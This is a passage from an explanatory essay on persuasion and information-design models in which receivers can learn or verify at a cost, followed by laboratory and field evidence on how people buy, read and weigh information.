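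Suppose learning lowers each buyer's payoff by half a unit per bit. As in Sims's model, buyers learn nothing if their belief is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and otherwise they learn until their belief reaches one of those values. If the seller keeps the lax rule, the 60 buyers with certificates all investigate. Half of them end at 0.8 and buy, and half end at 0.2 and don't, so he sells only 30 houses.

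He can sell the same 30 by building the buyers' research into his own rule, so that his messages move 30 buyers directly to a belief of 0.8, 30 to 0.2 and 40 to zero. None of them wants to learn more, because buyers with those beliefs would not have gone on learning. This step works because information is free for him and he can copy any signal that the buyers could have designed.

He can then do better. Of the 30 houses that buyers believe have a 0.2 chance of being sound, six are sound. He can certify those six along with one or two defective ones, 1.5 on average, and buyers will still believe that a certified house has at least a 0.8 chance of being sound. Their belief about the remaining houses drops to zero, but they were not going to buy those anyway. He now sells 37.5 houses on average.

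| Price of learning | Buyer's belief after a certificate | Houses sold out of 100 | How often buyers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning impossible | 0.50 | 60 | 70% |
| Half a unit per bit | 0.80 | 37.5 | 92.5% |
| A quarter of a unit per bit | 0.94 | 32 | 98% |

The buyers do no research in any row, but they benefit from being able to, because the seller has to give them enough information to make research pointless. An observer who saw that nobody checked a certificate might wrongly conclude that the option to check made no difference.

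In this model, the sender never gains when learning becomes easier for the receiver. With two states and two actions, easier learning never hurts the receiver either, provided that the sender benefits from persuasion and certain ties between his options don't arise. With more actions, easier learning can hurt her. In an example from Matysková and Montes, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants her number to be twice the state, while a more cautious sender wants it to equal the state. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and their own target.

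The sender keeps the receiver uncertain because she would always choose −2 or 2 if she knew the state. If she cannot learn for herself, he makes her 87.5 per cent sure of the state, the most certain she can be without choosing one of those extremes, and her expected loss is 2. If she can learn at a cost of 15 per unit of entropy (in natural logarithms), he has to stop at 84 per cent, because at 87.5 she would investigate. Her expected loss rises to about 2.25, and it peaks at nearly 2.7 as the cost falls towards 6. Below 6 he can no longer keep her from the extremes, so he tells her everything and her loss drops to zero.

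### When the rest comes as a single block

The argument that the seller can do the buyers' research for them assumes that buyers can learn as flexibly as he can design messages. Matysková and Montes show that it can fail when the receiver has only one source, with a fixed fee and a fixed accuracy, such as the body of the surveyor's report.

Suppose the seller controls the certificate but not the body, which has an accuracy of 0.8. If reading the body costs 0.1, buyers read it when their belief is between 0.3 and 0.7. Under the seller's best rule, buyers have a belief of 0.7 about certified houses and zero about the others. He sells 43 houses without anyone reading the body.

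Now suppose reading costs only 0.02, so that buyers read at beliefs between 0.22 and 0.78. To prevent all reading, the seller would have to raise the belief after a certificate to 0.78, and he would sell 38 houses. He does better if he certifies only 14 and leaves the buyers of the other 86 at a belief of 0.22, which is just high enough for them to read. The body is wrong one time in five and is favourable for about a third of those houses, so he sells another 28 or 29 and is back to about 43 in all. He can't get the same result by passing on the body's findings himself, because a buyer he told of a favourable finding would have a belief of 0.53 and would go and read the body herself.

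The cheaper report lowers the buyers' average payoff after costs from 0.87 to 0.78, because the seller stops telling them which houses are certainly defective. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier had already found that a receiver with this kind of information source may do better by committing to a worse source.

### Leaving the checking to the audience

In the October 2026 version of *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan assume that informing people costs the sender something and that he cannot see how much checking costs each of them. For example, a company that wants customers to accept a product might have to pay for trials, and its customers can look into the product themselves. Checking reveals the state for certain, and people can either check fully or not at all.

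A receiver accepts the offer if her belief that it is good, μ, is at least her threshold, t. Accepting a bad offer costs her 2t and rejecting a good one costs her 2(1 − t). The most she would pay to check is

2 × min{(1 − t)μ, t(1 − μ)}.

When μ is below t, she would reject the offer and risk missing a good one. The offer is good with probability μ, and she loses 2(1 − t) by missing it. When μ is above t, she would accept the offer and risk taking a bad one. The offer is bad with probability 1 − μ, and she loses 2t by taking it. A perfect check removes whichever risk she faces. If t is one half, the formula gives the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, which is Vaccari's result for the willingness to pay for a second part with an accuracy of 1.

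Receivers' checking costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so the share who check is the value of checking divided by that maximum. The sender wants acceptances, and his cost of information is proportional to the variance of the beliefs his message produces. A check can lose him an acceptance if the receiver was going to accept, but can win him one if she was going to reject and discovers that the offer is good.

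Suppose that 30 per cent of offers are good, every threshold is one half, and information is expensive, at 10 times the variance. When checking costs run from 0 to 1, the sender's best message moves 15 per cent of receivers to a belief of 0.50 and the rest to 0.26. In total, 17 per cent accept, and the sender's payoff after paying for the message is 0.10. When the maximum checking cost falls to 0.5, he discloses nothing. Receivers stay at 0.30, 60 per cent of them check, and the 18 per cent who find a good offer accept it. His payoff rises to 0.18 because the receivers' own checking replaces the message he used to pay for. The receivers also do better, as their average loss, including the cost of checking, falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

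If the price of information is below 2 instead, lower checking costs never reduce disclosure and sometimes increase it. The sender then wants good news to still be believed after a check, so he makes it more convincing, as the seller did for buyers who could learn at low cost. At a price between these two cases, lower checking costs can make everyone worse off. The table shows this for a price of 2.4, when the maximum checking cost falls from two thirds to one half.

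| | Maximum cost 0.67 | Maximum cost 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender discloses | Belief of 0.5 for 60%, certain bad news for 40% | Nothing |
| Receivers who check | 45% | 60% |
| Wrong choices | 7.5% | 12% |
| Average spending on checks | 0.113 | 0.090 |
| Receivers' average total loss | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| Sender's payoff | 0.231 | 0.180 |

At the lower cost, everyone who hears good news checks it, and half of them find that the offer is bad. The sender would get 0.156 by keeping the old message and 0.180 by disclosing nothing, so he withdraws the message. Receivers then check more often but are worse off, because they lose the certain bad news that used to settle the matter for 40 per cent of them. How often people check is therefore a poor measure of whether the lower cost helped them.

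Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this loss can affect receivers at every threshold near one half, on average over their possible checking costs. But the loss requires a fairly narrow combination of prices and thresholds that are close together. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, checking adds exactly as many acceptances as it removes, whatever it costs, so the sender discloses nothing if information has any price.

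They also let people share what they find. People then check less often, because they may hear the answer from someone else, but for any given message from the sender they are better off on average. In some cases where easier checking would make the sender disclose less, a little more sharing makes him disclose more.

### Why the two models disagree

In one model nobody checks and the sender always dislikes low checking costs, while in the other people check regularly and the sender may welcome low costs. People check in the second model mainly because the sender doesn't know their costs. If the house seller knew that a perfect check cost every buyer 0.2, he could raise buyers' belief in certified houses to 0.8, sell 37.5 of them and leave nobody with a reason to check. If he knows only that the costs lie between 0 and 1, no single certificate suits every buyer. He then does better by certifying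 60 houses at a belief of 0.5, although checks will lose him 15 of the sales. This is true even when certificates cost him nothing.

A sender gains from easier checking by the audience only if he has to pay for information, because he then has a reason to let the audience find things out for itself. Matysková and Montes's model therefore suits a seller who already has the evidence and only has to decide how much to share, while Lukyanov and Safaryan's suits one who must commission the evidence and faces a varied public.

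### Deciding before the message arrives

In all these models, the receiver sees the sender's message without effort. In *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025), she has to make an effort to see it. She knows how the sender produces his messages but not what this one contains, and she chooses the probability of seeing it. If she misses it, she acts on her prior.

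The lax certificate doesn't work on such a receiver, because it would leave the house buyer no better off on average and she wouldn't pay anything to look at it. Suppose that looking costs 0.1 and that the buyer believes a certified house is good with probability y. The certificate is then worth 0.6 − 0.3/y to her, which equals 0.1 when y is 0.6, so the seller certifies 50 houses instead of 60. If looking cost 0.2, he would have to raise y to 0.75 and could certify only 40.

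Dall'Ara's sender therefore gives more information when attention takes effort, whereas the sender in Matysková and Montes's two-state model gives more when learning is easy. The results differ because Dall'Ara's sender needs the receiver's attention and has to offer her something worth having, while the other sender gives information so that she will not look any further.

Dall'Ara also allows for receivers whose costs and alternatives the sender cannot see, and for a quality that can take any value between 0 and 1. If receivers' alternatives cluster around a single typical value, the sender can do no better than to reveal qualities below a cutoff exactly and disclose only that the rest are above it. Suppose that every quality is equally likely and the cutoff is 0.4. Qualities above the cutoff then average 0.7. If attention costs 0.05, receivers pay attention when their alternative is worth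 between 0.32 and 0.62. As in Vaccari's model, those whose alternatives are worth very little or a lot don't pay attention.

If the sender raised the limit to 0.5, good news would be rarer but would indicate an average quality of 0.75. People with alternatives worth up to 0.65 would then pay attention, and no one with low-value alternatives would stop paying attention. Dall'Ara proves that, under some further conditions, introducing a small cost of attention leads the sender to raise the limit.

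Dall'Ara's receiver chooses how closely to look before seeing the first part, like someone who must order the full report before seeing the summary, so unlike High she cannot look harder at contrary news. When the receiver chooses after seeing the first part, the sender can use each message to influence how closely she looks, as the milk producer does with glass.

Senders can also steer readers towards more scrutiny. Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives*, develop an idea from a 2006 paper by Anderson and Renault, in which a buyer sees an advertisement free and never buys without inspecting the goods. Suppose a flat has a 0.3 chance of being worth 1 to a tenant and is otherwise worth nothing to her, a visit costs 0.1, and she could rent another flat that is worth 0.8. The visit would gain her 0.2 if she liked the flat, or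 0.06 on average, so she doesn't go. The landlord therefore wants the advertisement, which is the free part of the signal, to raise her estimate of that chance to at least 0.5, which makes the visit worth its cost.

In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), the sender produces evidence over time, both sides bear a cost for as long as this continues, and the listener can stop and act at any moment. The certificate that sold 60 houses would fail with this listener too, because a buyer who expects to gain nothing from it wouldn't start listening.

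## What experiments and reading data show

Vaccari calls for a laboratory test of the two-part model but reports none. Such a test would have to fix people's priors, show everyone one signal for free, and then offer exactly one more for sale. Each existing experiment does some of this. In most of them, people respond to factors such as stakes, costs and contrary news, but less strongly than the models predict.

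### Closer reading of contrary evidence

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues later reinterpreted. Their 48 students, half supporters and half opponents, also thought that whichever study agreed with them was the better one. In 1996 Kari Edwards and Edward Smith timed people as they judged arguments on issues they had opinions about. People took longer over arguments that went against their beliefs and had more thoughts about them, mostly objections.

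The extra time fits High, who reads on only after contrary news. But the students in 1979 read both studies, so skipping evidence cannot explain why their opinions moved apart. Nobody knows how accurate they thought each study was, so we can't calculate what they should have believed afterwards. They also estimated their own change of opinion, which may differ from the actual change.

People can judge evidence harshly and still take it into account. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda in which women read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than other readers did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

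Tappin and colleagues measured beliefs before and after a signal of known accuracy. In their first study, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half of the statements would favour the Democrats if true, and half the Republicans. After each judgement, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times in three. Someone who started at 60 per cent and saw TRUE should have moved to 75 per cent. After going through all the statements, participants judged each one again. They also took a test of reflection, in which each question had a tempting wrong answer.

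People with higher scores on the test ended closer to the Bayesian answer when the researchers measured distance from it as a difference (the correlation between score and distance was −0.20). When they used a ratio, the correlation was only −0.06, which could be chance. High scorers also responded more than low scorers to news that favoured their party, and less to news that did not. Both differences, which could look like bias, brought high scorers closer to the Bayesian answer, because low scorers tended to make too much of unwelcome news and too little of welcome news.

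Earlier experiments suggested that clever partisans are the most biased. In one from 2013, Dan Kahan told some people that those who accept climate change do better on the reflection test, and told others the reverse. People rated the test as more valid when the result flattered their side, and this effect was strongest among high scorers. Tappin and colleagues object that changing the reported result also changes whether it fits a person's prior beliefs about the subject, so the design cannot separate party loyalty from ordinary reliance on those beliefs.

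Their own result is some evidence against Dorst's prediction that people who think harder become more biased. It isn't decisive, because Dorst's explanation relies on people searching for flaws, and the word TRUE has none to find. The experiment also cannot test whether the effort of reading causes apparent bias, because there is nothing to skip. It does show that people make mistakes even when the evidence takes almost no time to read, and that in this study the mistakes did not consistently favour their own party.

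### Buying too little when information is cheap

In the hiring experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, 3,200 people each judged whether five candidates were in the top half on a maths and science test. For each candidate, they knew what share of candidates of that sex were in the top half, either 40 or 60 per cent. Half of the evaluators could buy up to five signals about each candidate, at 5 cents per signal, and the others had to look at all five. Each signal had an accuracy of 0.75. Evaluators earned $7 for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one.

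The first signal raises an evaluator's chance of being right from 60 to 75 per cent, so it is worth almost a dollar. An ideal evaluator always buys at least three. Suppose her first two signals both agree with her starting opinion. Three contrary signals in a row would still change her mind, and the chance of this is worth about 9 cents. Checking for this costs her about 7 cents on average, because she can stop as soon as one more signal agrees.

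The evaluators bought 2.3 of the five signals on average, and in a quarter of cases they bought none. They were wrong 25 per cent of the time, while those who had to see all five were wrong 16 per cent of the time. Someone who used all five signals perfectly would be wrong about 10 per cent of the time. So about six percentage points of the error came from using the signals badly and another nine from not buying all of them.

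Mental effort might explain this, but saving time cannot, because the researchers replaced each unbought signal with a dull task of about the same length. Only one participant in ten received a bonus, for one of the five candidates, so a signal with a stated value of almost a dollar was worth about 2 cents on average. The price shrank in the same proportion, but the effort of thinking about a signal did not. The researchers cannot rule out that some people were sensibly avoiding this effort.

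Evaluators were more likely to buy another signal when the last one contradicted the group's record, by 3 percentage points after the first signal and 8 points after the second. After the third and fourth signals there was no clear difference. Vaccari's agent treats contrary and confirming news differently only when the cost of a further signal lies between the most she would pay after one kind and the most she would pay after the other. At 5 cents, a further signal was worth buying after either kind, so the experiment is a weak test of this prediction.

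The experiment would be a strong test if the researchers made a small change and gave everyone the first signal free, then sold only one more, for 25 cents. If both signals had an accuracy of 0.75, an evaluator who started 60 per cent sure of one answer would be 82 per cent sure after a free signal that agreed, and the second signal would be worth nothing to her. After a free signal that disagreed, she would be 67 per cent sure of the other answer and would pay up to 54 cents for the second. To test for polarization as well, the researchers would have to make the signal for sale more accurate than the free one.

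The experiment comes closer to testing whether unread evidence causes apparent bias. Evaluators rated a candidate from a group with a 60 per cent pass rate more highly when the other group's rate was 40 per cent than when it was also 60, although the other group's rate was irrelevant. Evaluators who chose how much evidence to see were about 5 percentage points more likely to pass the candidate when the other group's rate was 40 per cent. Among those who had to see all the signals, the difference was less than 1 point and could have been chance. If the bias had come from misreading signals, as with Rabin and Schrag's teacher, making evaluators see all of them should not have removed it.

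Some bias did remain in people's intermediate beliefs. After two negative signals, those who had to see everything were 3.6 points more optimistic about a candidate from the favoured group than about an identical candidate whose group had no such advantage. The signals were minus signs, which nobody can misread, so these people must have given them too little weight. The people who bought nothing had also been swayed twice as strongly by the irrelevant comparison from the start. In the two-part model, a person's prior determines whether she reads on, and here the people whose priors most needed correcting were the least likely to read on.

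The students in the jar experiment by Aycinena and colleagues made the opposite mistake, buying far too many draws at prices that were mostly too high. Both results would follow if the amount people will pay for information varies less than its real value does. Novák and colleagues found this pattern when they asked volunteers to put a price on advice.

### People who are too sure of what they know

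Somebody who overestimates how much she already knows will also underestimate what the rest of a report could teach her. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, call this kind of overconfidence overprecision and add it to a model with a Shannon cost. The agent estimates a quantity, such as someone's age, and gives new evidence the weight

v/(v + s) − λ/(2φv),

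or zero if that is negative. Here v is the variance she attaches to her own first estimate, s is the variance of the error in the evidence, λ is the cost of attention, and φ is how much being wrong matters to her.

Suppose that v and s are both 4 and φ is 2. If the cost λ rises from 1 to 2, the weight on the evidence falls from 0.44 to 0.38. For an overprecise agent who thinks that v is only 2, the weight falls from 0.21 to 0.08, which is about twice as large a drop. Raising the stakes φ shrinks the effect of the cost toward zero, but she still gives the evidence a weight of one third when the correct weight is one half.

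Researchers showed 1,200 people in Germany historical group photographs and asked them to guess the average age of the people pictured. One photograph showed the physicists at the 1927 Solvay Conference, whose average age was 46. Participants guessed 56 on average. They expected to be off by about 5 years but were off by about 11. After five photographs, the researchers told two thirds of the participants whether their guesses had been further from the truth than they expected, or closer. Everyone then estimated the average age in five more photographs, saw the ages of fifteen people in each, and could revise their guess. For half of the participants, the researchers scattered these ages among 85 irrelevant words.

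Participants who saw only the ages and had received no feedback gave the ages a weight of 0.60. Irrelevant words lowered that weight by about 0.14. People who had learned that they were overprecise gave the ages about 0.07 more weight than others did. The planned analysis found no sign that overprecision made the irrelevant words more damaging. A more detailed analysis did find one, and the researchers suspect that the feedback had also changed how difficult people thought the task was. They devised that analysis after seeing the first result, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the finding.

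Participants in this experiment did not choose whether to look at the ages, so it tests how the effort of paying attention affects beliefs, not whether people decide to make that effort. The average weight on the ages could have fallen because everyone used them a little less, or because nearly a quarter of the people who would otherwise have used them ignored them altogether, which is closer to Vaccari's model. The viewing times favour the first explanation. The typical participant spent about ten seconds on the plain display and about 1.4 seconds longer on the cluttered one, so most people do not seem to have given up.

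### Same beliefs, different questions

In the two-part model, the beliefs of two people with the same prior, stakes and costs never diverge. Novák and colleagues show that they can diverge if the two people differ in what they already have, because they then ask different questions. Suppose a new policy is worth somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so Anna and Ben both expect 0.5. Anna's present situation is worth 0.7 to her and Ben's is worth 0.3 to him, so Anna needs to know only whether the policy is worth more than 0.7, and Ben only whether it is worth more than 0.3. If its true value is 0.5, Anna correctly learns that it is below 0.7 and lowers her estimate to 0.35, while Ben correctly learns that it is above 0.3 and raises his to 0.65.

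Novák and colleagues call this *state pooling*, because each person lumps together all the values that would lead to the same choice. They prove that it also occurs under a Shannon cost, where the answers are imprecise. In that case, two people who start with the same expectation move apart on average whenever the true value lies between the values of their present situations. If they start with different expectations, they move apart on average when the more optimistic person would gain from the policy and the other would lose. An observer who knew the true value could predict in advance which way each would move, but Anna and Ben could not, because their estimates average out to 0.5 over all the values that the policy might have. The result requires at least three states, because a two-state model has no middle value for them to disagree about.

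One experiment tested the theory on 85 volunteers at Columbia University. A box held a red ball worth 10 points, a yellow ball worth 50 or a blue ball worth 80, and each point was a one per cent chance of winning $15. Participants could take the box or a safe option worth either 30 or 65 points. Someone with a safe option of 30 needs to know whether the ball is red, and someone with 65 needs to know whether it is blue. If the ball is yellow, learning only that it isn't red raises the expected value of the box from 47 points to 65, and learning only that it isn't blue lowers it to 30.

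In the main task the advisors were less reliable than this. Each would show a black or a white card, with known probabilities that depended on the colour of the ball. Participants picked one of two advisors before choosing between the box and the safe option. In 11 pairs, which advisor was better depended on the value of the safe option. Participants chose the advisor that was better for a safe option of 30 in 66 per cent of cases when the safe option was 30, and in 30 per cent of cases when it was 65. The resulting gap in beliefs was 32 per cent as large as the theory predicts.

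Most of the shortfall came from the choice of advisor. The safe option changed that choice by 36 percentage points instead of 100. Participants' stated beliefs were also slightly too cautious, with about 0.83 of the correct slope. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.83 gives about 0.30, close to the observed figure. Risk aversion explained little. People seemed to care about things besides usefulness. When two advisors were equally useful, they preferred the one who could sometimes show for certain whether the box was better than the safe option.

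The advisors were free, so the experiment shows which source people choose but not whether they would pay for one. The researchers also never observed two people's beliefs diverging. They calculated the polarization from the same participants' choices under the two safe options and average beliefs elicited in a separate task. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much polarization there would be among people who came to a question with their own situations and opinions.

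### How accuracy responds to pay

Under the Shannon cost, someone who starts out thinking two states equally likely should identify the true one with odds of e^(r/λ), where r is the reward for being right, so doubling the reward doubles the logarithm of those odds. Dean and Neligh tested this with a screen of 100 balls, either 49 or 51 of them red. Fifty-two people judged which it was, 50 times at each of four rewards, and Caplin and colleagues report how often they were right. A reward of 5 meant a 5 per cent chance of winning $40. The last two columns of the table show what the Shannon cost implies if we choose λ to match the results at either the lowest or the highest reward.

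| Reward | Right answers | Prediction if λ fits the lowest reward | Prediction if λ fits the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | Over 99% | 62% |
| 70 | 72% | Over 99% | 69% |
| 95 | 75% | Over 99% | 75% |

No single value of λ comes close to fitting these results. People were already careful when almost nothing was at stake, and a reward 19 times as large made them only a little more accurate. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, found the same pattern when they paid 600 people either 5 cents or $1.25 for each right answer about a grid of 225 balls, of which 115 were one colour. The lower-paid group was right 63 per cent of the time. The higher-paid group spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid and was right 69 per cent of the time. With a fixed λ, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer should have grown 25-fold, but it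 grew by half.

These are averages over people who may find the task more or less tiring, and such a mixed group would respond to pay more gradually than any one member. The comparison in the table is therefore only a rough test. Dean and Neligh's own tests also gave evidence against the Shannon formula, and Tommaso Denti later found that the same data conflict with the wider family of attention costs that equal the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues assume a cost from this family in their theorem that free advice never harms decisions when there are only two states.

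A fixed-capacity model, which implies equal accuracy at every reward, does no better in most cases. Caplin and colleagues reject it for the task with 100 balls, for picking the most common shape among 24, and for counting about 40 dots. In the shapes task, raising the reward 32-fold increased accuracy from 63 to 68 per cent. In the dots task, accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher in the best-paid quarter of trials than in the worst-paid quarter.

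Results from two other tasks were consistent with a fixed capacity. When people judged how many of seven equations were correct, higher stakes raised accuracy only from 83 to 84 per cent, perhaps because it was already high. When they judged the size of an angle, accuracy hardly changed, probably because staring at an angle for longer doesn't help. Written evidence can resemble either kind of task. Someone who has not yet read the body of a surveyor's report can still gain by trying harder, as the dot counters could, but once she has read it, higher stakes cannot make the surveyor more accurate.

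### Judging how carefully others have looked

Vaccari's full-information observer assumes that other people have read everything. To avoid this mistake, observers must work out how attentive other people had reason to be. Dasaratha and He asked a second group of 393 people to estimate how accurate the first group had been at each rate of pay.

On average, participants underestimated the accuracy of both groups, at 56 and 62 per cent, but the difference between their estimates was almost exactly right. However, only 55 per cent thought that the better-paid group was more accurate, while 19 per cent expected no difference and 25 per cent expected the better-paid group to be worse. Participants also estimated the probability of each answer when a better-paid and a worse-paid person had disagreed. They did this twice, and only 22 per cent gave more weight to the better-paid person both times.

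Some of this is probably noise. Participants made the two estimates of accuracy with other tasks in between, so even someone who understood the effect of pay might have given inconsistent numbers. But those who were better at counting balls were also more likely to judge the effect of pay correctly, while those who spent longer on the questions were not. This suggests that some people did not understand the effect. They would probably also mistake High's partial reading for bias.

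In another task, participants examined a grid, made a first guess, saw the guess of someone from the first group, and then made a final guess that could earn them 50 cents. The free signal therefore comes after the costly one, the reverse of the order in Vaccari's model. Under a Shannon cost, or any other symmetric cost from the same family, someone who expects a free signal should either learn enough to ignore it or learn nothing and follow it. For the Sims agent who pays half a unit per bit, learning gives an accuracy of 0.8 at a cost of 0.139, for a net payoff of 0.661. She should therefore examine the grid if the other person is right 63 per cent of the time, but not if that person is right 69 per cent of the time.

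Participants who expected to see a lower-paid person's guess spent about 26 seconds on each grid. Those who expected to see a higher-paid person's guess spent about 32 seconds, although the theory implies that they should have spent less time. About 20 per cent of people who had looked for at least ten seconds changed their guess when the other person contradicted it. The design may explain part of the difference in time, because participants with higher-paid partners had earned $1.25 an answer in two practice rounds and may have got into the habit of looking longer.

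Participants often did well to change their guesses. With a higher-paid partner, their first guesses were right 68 per cent of the time and the partner's 69 per cent, but their final guesses were right 73 per cent of the time. Combining two yes-or-no signals could not produce this gain, because the best policy would be to follow the more accurate one, which was right only 69 per cent of the time. The participants must have had some idea of when their own count was unreliable. Mungan's objection to yes-or-no tests applies here, since people get graded evidence from their own efforts as well as from doctors' tests.

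### Headlines and fine print

Outside the laboratory, people see a headline without effort but must spend time to read the article behind it. Dasaratha and He cite research by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, who found that only 25 per cent of Facebook users who re-share a link from someone else's post click on it first. The data covered more than 35 million public posts from 2017 to 2020. People were more likely to share political links without opening them when the content matched their own leanings, as one would expect if an agreeable headline made them confident enough not to read on.

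The figure probably overstates how rarely people open links. Somebody who opens an article and finds that it doesn't support its headline may decide not to share it, and so isn't counted. Some people who share an article without opening it may have read the story elsewhere. It is also unclear how much people lose by sharing something wrong. Like Downs's voter, they may bear so little of the harm from a mistake that even a short article isn't worth their time.

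Contract terms go unread even more often. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The two-part model can explain this if a shopper who has seen the price and the product expects ordinary terms, which would not change her decision. But shoppers who wrongly felt sure that the terms were harmless, or who never noticed the link, would behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask shoppers what terms they expected, and then see whether they would still have bought the software after reading the actual terms.
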